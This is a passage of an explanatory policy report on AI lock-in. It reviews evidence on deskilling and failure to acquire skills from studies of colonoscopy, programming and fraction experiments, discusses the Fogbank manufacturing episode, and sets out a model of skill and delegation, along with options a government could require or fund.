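# Policy options for preventing AI lock-in: what a government could require and what it could fund

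## What is AI lock-in, and what could a government do about it?

AI lock-in is dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) that people cannot reverse, or can reverse only with great difficulty, because they have lost the ability to do the work themselves or never developed it. For example, a hospital that uses AI software to help read scans would be locked in if its doctors could no longer read them safely without the software and nobody on the staff could teach them how. A hospital can go from merely using AI to being locked in over several years without anyone choosing it, which is the main reason governments might take an interest.

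*Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues to AI safety researchers that excessive reliance on AI leads people to lose skills and so become less able to function independently. Whole systems are then vulnerable when the AI is unavailable or compromised, for instance by an attacker. According to the paper, safety research has concentrated on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to produce what people intend, and on regulating social effects such as unemployment. Lock-in can arise even if both efforts succeed. An AI system could do exactly what its users wanted and put none of them out of a job, but still leave them unable to work without it.

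Kim and colleagues use scenarios to trace this sequence for individuals, society and the nation, from one person's fading skill to infrastructure failure across a country. Who can step in differs at each level. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *If AI hasn't taken your job, it may be sapping your skillset*, a company employee surnamed Choi described using AI out of habit and feeling less able to find problems and handle work alone. A colleague can cover for Choi, but there may be no such colleague once a whole profession relies on the same tools. If those tools run in a few data centres or come from a foreign supplier, one failure can reach every user on the same day. Kim and colleagues expect that service disruptions and geopolitical conflicts could dramatically amplify the damage.

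Their guidance covers each level, and its main recommendation is to act before dependence becomes entrenched, meaning before the skills, staff, training and equipment for working without AI disappear and going back becomes expensive. Kim and colleagues also hold that lock-in is already emerging at all three levels. Scenarios cannot settle whether it is, because they can show only that a sequence of events is coherent. To know how far along that sequence a country has gone, somebody has to measure unaided performance, which is how well people do a task with the AI switched off.

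Gartner, a research and advisory firm, uses the same phrase in its business advice. In its *AI’s Double-Edged Sword*, AI lock-in occurs when employees stop practising foundational tasks and can no longer question or repair what the AI produces. Gartner predicts that by 2030 half of enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical job roles. It also predicts that by 2028 AI will train and coach 40% of employees entering new roles, up from less than 5%. These are forecasts from a company that sells advice on the problem, so they are weak evidence. Gartner's definition is close to that of Kim and colleagues, but it considers only the firm and the firm's own losses from operating errors, damaged reputation and higher hiring costs. If firms bore all the losses from lock-in, they would have good reason to prevent it themselves, and a government could largely leave them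 to do so. Kim and colleagues describe a wider problem, in which the skills lost by a hospital or a power company become a problem for people who had no part in the decision to rely on AI.

### Other things called lock-in

"Lock-in" has three other meanings that are common enough in writing about AI to cause confusion. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use it for the permanent entrenchment of particular values or of a particular group's power, which advanced AI might make possible. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues apply it to beliefs. They hypothesise that AI models absorb what people think, reinforce it and feed it back to them, until ideas become less diverse and false beliefs may stick. The commercial meaning, vendor lock-in, is dependence on a single supplier because switching is difficult. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends this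 meaning to organisations that build their tools, tests and staff skills around one company's AI models.

Vendor lock-in is the kind of lock-in most easily confused with AI lock-in. If a government required suppliers to make their systems interchangeable, a hospital could quickly replace one diagnostic program with another, but its doctors would be no better at working without one.

In economics, a switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing products. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, treats lost skill as an unusual switching cost because the user incurs it on leaving AI, not on adopting it, and it grows with the length of use. Lambiotte compares two people who use AI in the same way today, one who took it up recently after years of independent practice and one who has relied on it for a long time. A survey of AI use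 would record them as identical, although only the first could easily stop using it. This argument comes from a mathematical model and does not estimate how large the cost is in any real occupation, but it explains why adoption figures are a poor measure of lock-in.

### How a hospital department could become locked in

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Suppose a colonoscopy department buys software that marks suspected polyps on the live video. The doctors are experienced, but the software finds polyps they would have missed, and patients benefit.

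The doctors have begun cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an external tool. People have always done this, with shopping lists and maps for example, and it is the reason for buying the software. The machine now does part of the visual search, so the doctor can give more attention to steering the camera.

Offloading allows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the doctor half-notices a flat, pale patch, sees that the software has not marked it, and moves on. The doctor still has the skill but has not acted on it. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a 2023 experiment that Harvard Business School researchers ran with 758 consultants. On a business problem outside the AI's strengths, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Automation bias may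 explain this, though the consultants may have gone wrong for other reasons. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites 2021 work by Fügener and colleagues, whose model implied that people working with AI can also lose the knowledge that the AI lacks. This would be serious for the hospital, because a doctor without that knowledge could no longer catch what the software misses.

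After some months of this, the doctors may begin to lose the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. There is some evidence of it in this procedure. According to Communications of the ACM, endoscopists who had routinely used AI found precancerous lesions at a rate of 22.4% when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. Inexperience does not explain the drop, because the doctors were Polish specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

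The word "deskilling" has an older use that can mislead. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a study by Kunst, who used wage and employment data from over 160 countries to examine falling demand for skilled production workers. In that study, the jobs disappeared first and the skills followed. In the colonoscopy department, the job, title and salary remain, so neither the payroll nor national employment statistics show that the skill has gone.

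A trainee who joins the department a year after the software arrived never has a skill to lose, because the software does the searching that would have taught the trainee to search. The usual designs offer little protection against this failure to acquire a skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports evidence that decision aids giving a recommendation with an explanation do not seem to improve people's own decision-making. In 1983, when former manual operators were supervising automated systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that those systems were relying on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have", a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

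Policymakers need different tests and remedies for deskilling and for failure to acquire a skill. A before-and-after test will detect deskilling in an experienced doctor, but it will miss the problem in a trainee, who has no earlier skill level to compare against. An evaluator would instead need to compare trainees who learned with the software against others who learned without it. The experienced doctor may only need practice, while the trainee needs a teacher, and the people who could teach are approaching retirement.

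Meanwhile, the hospital also changes how it works because of the software. It books more patients per session, leaves a senior post unfilled, and stops having a second doctor review doubtful cases. Each change is a sensible saving while the software works, but together they use up the department's fallback capacity, which is the people, procedures and equipment that let an organisation keep working when its AI is unavailable.

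How much that matters depends on how likely such a failure is, how long it would last, and how important and urgent the procedure is, questions that *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises. If the software is down for a day, the hospital can postpone routine screening with little harm. It cannot postpone screening for three months, or delay the procedure for a patient who is bleeding. Failures that nobody notices are worse. If an update makes the software less accurate, only a doctor who can still find polyps unaided could tell.

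Even if the managers did find out, they might leave the software running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how people could lose control of AI, makes the general point that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Dependence also tends to reinforce itself. *When Autonomy Breaks* draws on Arnold and Sutton's account, in which efficiency gains lead firms to adopt a technology that deskills their staff, who then rely on it more.

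### Which losses matter

Most losses of skill do not require government action. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic since the introduction of the calculator, from broad deskilling across connected abilities such as writing, critical reasoning and judgment. Losing mental arithmetic is tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is well defined, and errors usually do little harm. The paper argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, meet none of these conditions well, because people use them for almost everything and they are not yet dependably correct.

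*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises an objection to preserving human skills, which is that AI will presumably become more reliable, and it will then matter less if doctors lack the skills of earlier generations. This is a fair reply to worries about wrong answers, but a much poorer one to worries about outages, sabotage or a supplier withdrawing its service, because even a fully accurate system can become unavailable. Unlike a calculator, much current AI needs a network connection, and this dependence seems a better guide to which skills need protecting than the accuracy of the latest model.

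### What a government could require or fund

A government can address lock-in by legally requiring organisations and professions to keep certain abilities, or by funding abilities that nobody else would pay to keep. Proposals of both kinds exist, and they would take effect at different points in the hospital example.

Many of them concern automation bias. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists measures against over-reliance and deskilling. For example, organisations should state when staff must question the AI's output, and interfaces should discourage approval without review. Both measures are inexpensive and probably worth having, but they do little about lost skill, because a doctor could comply with both and still go a year without performing an unaided colonoscopy.

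Measures that preserve the skill itself are more demanding. Gartner recommends that employees keep exercising core skills through simulations, job rotations and shadowing. A law could go further and require staff to do a set share or number of tasks without AI. In medicine, if the software does find more polyps, patients examined without it would get a worse examination for the sake of patients in some future outage. Practice on simulators and recorded video might avoid this, provided the skill carries over to real examinations.

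*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three kinds of fallback capacity: independent backup systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, similarly favours limiting AI's authority over high-risk actions and keeping it reversible, with people able to take over. Testing matters most, because a hospital can quickly write a plan for working without its software, but the plan won't work if the doctors it names have lost the skill.

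A government could fund what individual employers and software companies neglect. One candidate is skill-preserving design, which means building AI systems so that users keep or gain the ability to do the task themselves. A trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, described in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), gives the idea some support. Students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17 percent worse on an unaided exam than students who had never used AI, while a tutor built to make students work through the problem produced no such harm. A government could also fund training. Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* calls apprenticeships and short courses insufficient if they ignore deskilling, and recommends training in which workers reason on their own before they consult the AI.

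The table applies the main options to the colonoscopy department.

| Instrument | Directed at | What it could mean for the department | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Organisations using AI in critical work | Doctors complete a set number of examinations or simulations without the software; the department rehearses an outage | Deskilling; loss of fallback capacity |
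| Legal requirement | Schools, including medical schools | Students learn to recognise polyps, and sit exams, without the software | Failure to acquire a skill |
| Legal requirement | Licensing bodies | Doctors pass a test of unaided performance to gain a licence and to renew it | Deskilling; failure to acquire a skill |
| Legal requirement | AI developers | The software has a mode that holds back its marks until the doctor has recorded a judgment | Automation bias; deskilling |
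| Public funding | Skill-preserving design | Researchers test whether doctors who use that mode keep their skill, and whether patients lose by it | Deskilling; failure to acquire a skill |
| Public funding | Training | The state pays for supervised practice without AI, which slows the department down | Failure to acquire a skill |
| Public funding | Reserve skills | A regional group of doctors stays in practice without AI, ready to cover an outage or to teach | Loss of fallback capacity |
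| Public funding | Measurement | Independent examiners test unaided performance every few years in a sample of hospitals | Ignorance of whether skills are declining |

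## Does using AI reduce what people can do without it?

Most of the measures in the table above are worth their cost only if relying on AI leaves people less able to work without it. Several experiments have found that people do worse on a task just after losing an AI assistant, and that they often learn less about a new subject when an assistant helps them. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills is much weaker. It comes mainly from one seriously flawed study of colonoscopy, and a newer study of the same procedure found no loss.

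People may score poorly without AI because they have lost a skill or never acquired it. They may also be able to do the task but make less effort, because working alone feels slow after a run of instant answers. Studies often don't establish which of these causes explains a poor score.

People who are only making less effort should recover after a rest, or once something important depends on the result, so low effort may need no policy. Requiring experienced doctors to practise without their software would be justified only if they were losing their skills.

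If low effort causes the gap, the gap should close when researchers retest people a day later or pay them for correct answers. Deskilling is the hardest to establish because a before-and-after test has to span months of AI use.

### Lower effort just after losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three additional problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend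 on their score.

The second experiment repeated this with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which everybody did alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
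|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all. But someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with the assistant. The group working alone therefore lost its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of its own.

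Liu and colleagues pointed this out and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first took a short pretest without help, and the researchers used it to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it before the last three problems, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap fell to 6 points. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in skipping could easily be. The second experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect, at least for fractions, and it suggests the effect is small.

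A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rate mixes ability with willingness to try. In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half the size of the gap in solved problems. Unwillingness to try could therefore explain at most about half the gap, and only if everyone who skipped could have solved the problem. Some presumably skipped because they were stuck. Practice may account for the rest, since the people working alone had just done similar problems and seen corrections to their mistakes, while many in the AI group had copied answers. Deskilling is an implausible explanation for any of the gap, because adults do not forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes.

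How people used the assistant seems to have mattered, but the groups may have differed from the start. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. People who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant cannot teach anyone more about fractions than not having one, so these people were probably better at fractions or keener to begin with, and the ones who copied answers may have been weaker or less keen. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems and could have missed a real difference.

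Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Participants also had little reason to struggle with a fraction, because they earned the same $3.40 however they did. A doctor performing a procedure has a much stronger reason to keep looking.

In an experiment in Argentina that paid people for doing well, those who had used AI did no worse without it than those who had not. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem in a reply to an email from their boss, and gave some of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Straight afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause and answer recall questions without AI. The best performers could earn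 the equivalent of fifteen hours' pay at the minimum wage. Among people with less education, the AI users did slightly better, by about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). The gain among the better educated was too small to distinguish from zero.

This result does not refute that of Liu and colleagues, because the follow-up questions were about the same business problem. Participants could answer them by remembering the AI's diagnosis, which would not help much with a new problem. Cruces and colleagues present the follow-up as a check on whether people had merely delegated the work, and do not claim that it tests skill formation in general. They also found that heavy users of the assistant did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the task. Testing people on new problems with money at stake would show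 how much of the gap in the American experiments was due to unwillingness to try.

An after-effect could also grow with repeated use, so a single short session could understate it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review of research on what people can do after AI assistance, describes a study lasting several weeks. People's accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session, but their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over the weeks. The review also describes work by Karny and colleagues (2024), who found no later loss of skill after AI assistance and no carry-over of learning.

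### Learning less of something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code for the Python programming language that they had not used before. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution to either task. Everybody then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the package.

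Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they check code written by AI. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

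Shen and Tamkin think that the people without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Nobody in either group knew Trio at the start, so the experiment is evidence about failure to acquire a skill, not about deskilling. The experiment was small, and its conditions may have exaggerated the effect. Shen and Tamkin prompted the AI group to use the assistant and told everyone to work as fast as possible, an instruction that favours copying over study. A programmer who expects to use Trio for the next two years might try harder to understand it.

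After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six styles. In three of the styles, people did things like ask for explanations or ask only about concepts. Their average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%, so they learned about as much as people without AI, or more. In the other three styles, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. People who handed over the whole task were somewhat faster but learned little about the package. There were only 26 AI users, or about four per style, and they chose their own styles, so the differences in scores may reflect who chose each style, as with the hint-takers in the fraction experiment. The school mathematics trial described earlier is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers decided which students got which assistant.

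If AI users score lower on a test straight after a session, they may only have been less willing to try. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) helps address this because it tested students again 48 hours later. Of 55 programming students, 29 worked with AI and 26 without. The AI users got better grades on the task, 89% against 69%. They scored lower on a quiz about its content, with 41% against 53% at the end of the session and 39% against 52% on the second test.

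Impatience left over from a session would probably have worn off within two days, so the stable gap suggests that the AI users had learned less. Both groups then forgot at about the same rate. However, one quiz question required students to recall a line of code from their own submission, which is easier for someone who wrote it. A better test would have been to give both groups a new program to write.

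Other experiments found no loss of this kind. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a round of a board game with AI advice, and a comparison group of 100 played without it. Players with advice finished the round with about 27 of the 64 discs, against about 22 for the others. In later rounds without AI, the researchers found no reliable advantage for the players who had received advice. Shen and Tamkin cite two further studies in which the benefits of AI disappeared when people no longer had it, one by Wu and colleagues on office writing and one by Wiles and colleagues on consultants doing data analysis.

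These results count against the idea that any use of AI damages learning, but they don't support the hope that people will pick up a skill just by watching AI exercise it. One round of the board game may have been too little practice for anybody to learn much, which would have left little learning for the AI to prevent. A year of AI-assisted work is different, because an employee would normally expect to get better at the job in that time.

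*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a less favourable result with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly exist because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask. The researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change, but this is less reliable than randomly assigning who gets help.

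### Losing a skill already learned

The colonoscopy figures in the previous section come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study is observational. The researchers looked back at ordinary patient records and did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years of experience, worked in both periods.

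The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp. It is a good measure because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

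A lot else changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The doctors therefore saw a somewhat different group of patients and may have worked more hurriedly. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they did. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) highlights this missing information and also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the adjustment.

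On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they achieved before they had any AI. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern by lowering detection on all days. Deskilling could too, if the doctors searched less well on all days and the software made up only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards deskilling. They add that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of polyp-detecting software by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already declined.

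The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, a change small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is hard to see why software would damage the skills of women and largely spare those of men, so a few of the doctors may well have had an unusually good autumn by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

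Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such systems become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without them. The study cannot distinguish such a lapse in effort from deskilling, because the doctors kept using the software on other days throughout the second period.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in this Polish study, and treats it as an early signal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the same question with a better-suited design. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI,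 then with it, and then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found no significant change in either group's rate from before AI use to after it.

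This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted figures are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp to a 12% rise. The equivalent range in the Polish study was a fall of between 11% and 47%, so the two ranges overlap. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may never have come to rely on it, in which case using it would have had little effect on their own skill.

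Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so doctors' unaided performance may decline while they use AI and recover after they stop. If so, a hospital would still have reason to worry about the first patients it examined during an outage, but it would not be locked in, because its doctors would recover without special effort.

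Pedersen and colleagues describe a longer, three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

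The findings for trainees, if anything, favour AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with polyp-detecting software did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors are far too few to settle the question, but a plausible explanation is that the software teaches trainees to recognise polyps by repeatedly pointing them out on the live picture. A chatbot that gives a finished answer offers much less of this practice.

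The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are harder to interpret. Their first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, and junior doctors might normally improve in that time, so an unchanged score could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. But other research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that trainees level off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case these doctors had less left to learn. Only a comparison with trainees who never had the software could show which explanation is right.

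### Surveys and longer studies

Surveys are weak evidence of what people can do without AI, though they are often cited in arguments about AI and skill. In the best-known survey of workers, by Lee and colleagues (2025), people who use generative AI in their jobs reported that it made tasks feel mentally easier. Lee, quoted in Communications of the ACM, suggested that high confidence in AI could lead people to perceive less effort. The tool is meant to save effort, and someone who makes less effort with it may be as capable as ever without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that such answers describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill.

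Gerlich (2025) found that heavier users of AI tend to do worse on measures of critical thinking. He surveyed each person only once, so his data cannot show whether using AI weakened their critical thinking or whether people who find critical thinking difficult use AI more often.

People also can't easily judge their unaided ability, because they mostly see how they perform with help. In the logic puzzle experiment, people's results with AI were consistently better than their later results without it. In the board game, the players who did best with advice tended to do worse without it. A survey could therefore miss a real loss as easily as it could report one that had not happened.

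Few studies of chatbot use last longer than an afternoon. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting drops in performance. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues that followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who wrote with AI were worse at quoting from their essays, and brain recordings showed weaker connections between regions while they wrote. Both effects would be expected in people who were doing less of the writing, and neither shows that they had become worse writers. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that an irreversible decline in human reasoning is still a hypothesis, which nobody has yet tested over the years of daily use required.

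## When does a lost skill become hard to recover?

A person who has lost a skill can usually get it back by practising, in less time than it took to learn. Recovery is much harder once an organisation or profession has lost the people who could teach the skill, along with the records, equipment and junior posts through which newcomers learned it. Nobody knows how long AI would take to bring a profession to that point. One mathematical model links the danger to a particular level of AI ability, but there is little evidence for it, and the claim that recovery could take centuries conflicts with the model's equations.

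### Relearning by one person

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. He was quicker the second time, even when he could recall very little beforehand. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported on people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. They had forgotten a good deal within a few years, but much of what they still knew after that lasted for decades.

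Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones when people stop using them, according to a 1998 research review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. This matters here because AI mostly takes over mental work. A doctor who had relied on polyp-detecting software for years might still steer the camera well but be slower to notice a flat polyp.

Remembering syllables or school Spanish is very different from diagnosing patients, so a hospital cannot use these studies to estimate how many weeks of practice its doctors would need. The studies suggest that deskilling alone rarely amounts to lock-in, provided people have time to practise and somebody to correct them. The Norwegian colonoscopy results are consistent with this, if the researchers are right that doctors recover once they stop using the software. But trainees who never learned the skill would have to learn it from scratch.

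### Loss by an institution

Teachers matter because textbooks leave out much of what a profession knows. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, and newcomers learn it by working beside someone who has it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, drawing on interviews with designers and on the history of countries that had information about earlier bombs but still had to work out much for themselves. They concluded that if the designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing.

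The United States later had a small-scale test of this argument. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, NNSA had few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived.

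The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility on the site in 30 years, and GAO lists the lack of recent building experience among the factors that made problems more likely. Work in the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when its funding went to other programmes, and resumed only in part. The agency shelved the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

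In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million for production, $23 million for reviving the substitute, and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice. The total, which excludes the cost of the new Fogbank plant, was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion then estimated for the W76 programme.

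Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's reply to the audit, in which the NNSA denies that it lost the recipe. The NNSA admits that retirements complicated the restart, and describes the new material as at least as good as the old. The agency has an obvious reason to deny losing knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons, but GAO also puts most of the blame on management, and notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the delay in the programme. The Center likewise reads the audit as evidence of mismanagement rather than missing expertise.

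A later finding complicates the argument about tacit knowledge. According to an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, the original makers had unknowingly depended on an impurity in their raw material, and a modern cleaning process removed it. No retired worker could have passed this on, because nobody had known it. An organisation that keeps doing a job may preserve conditions it does not know it needs, and even good records and long interviews with departing staff would not capture them.

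The agency named Fogbank as one of its highest risks in 2000 but was not producing it successfully until spring 2008. NukeWatch, which favours disarmament, understates this difficulty when it concludes that the agency only had to give the work some priority. The episode is evidence that institutional loss can be slow and expensive to repair, but the loss was not permanent.

Most skills that AI might displace would be easier to recover than the ability to make Fogbank, because they are not secret. A hospital whose doctors could no longer find polyps unaided could recruit from another hospital or send its trainees abroad. This would work only while doctors elsewhere still learned without the software, so a country would need to know how doctors are trained at home and abroad to judge how reversible its dependence was. Time would be a bigger problem for the hospital than for the Navy, which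 could keep its old warheads for another year. Patients who need an urgent procedure cannot wait while a hospital retrains its doctors.

### A model of skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate when dependence becomes irreversible. The three are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Their model follows two quantities. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes over time:

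dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Everything before the minus sign is learning, and everything after it is forgetting. The parts of the learning term are:

- α, the speed of learning.
- (H + ε), which makes people learn faster when they already know something. The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows somebody with no skill to start learning at all.
- (1 − H), which slows learning as people approach mastery.
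- (1 − D), the share of the work people still do themselves, since only that work gives them practice.

In the forgetting term, β sets how fast people lose skill. They also lose it faster when they have more of it and when they delegate more.

Skill stays level when learning and forgetting are equal. Suppose α and β are the same and a doctor's skill is 0.8. Learning is then 0.81 × 0.2 × (1 − D), or 0.162 × (1 − D), and forgetting is 0.8 × D. The two are equal when D is about 0.17, so the doctor can hand about 17% of the work to AI and stay at 0.8. If the doctor delegates more, skill falls until it settles at a lower level.

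The table gives that level for other shares, calculated from the same equation. The right-hand column uses the baseline rates from Park and colleagues' simulations, 0.05 for learning and 0.03 for forgetting.

| Share of work delegated | Final skill, equal rates | Final skill, simulation rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

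If people learned and forgot at equal rates, someone who still did half the work alone would end up with a tenth of full skill. That seems implausible for a doctor who performs every second colonoscopy unaided. The rates used in the simulation predict a smaller loss, so the result depends heavily on how fast people actually learn and forget.

In practice people also change how much they delegate, which the second equation describes:

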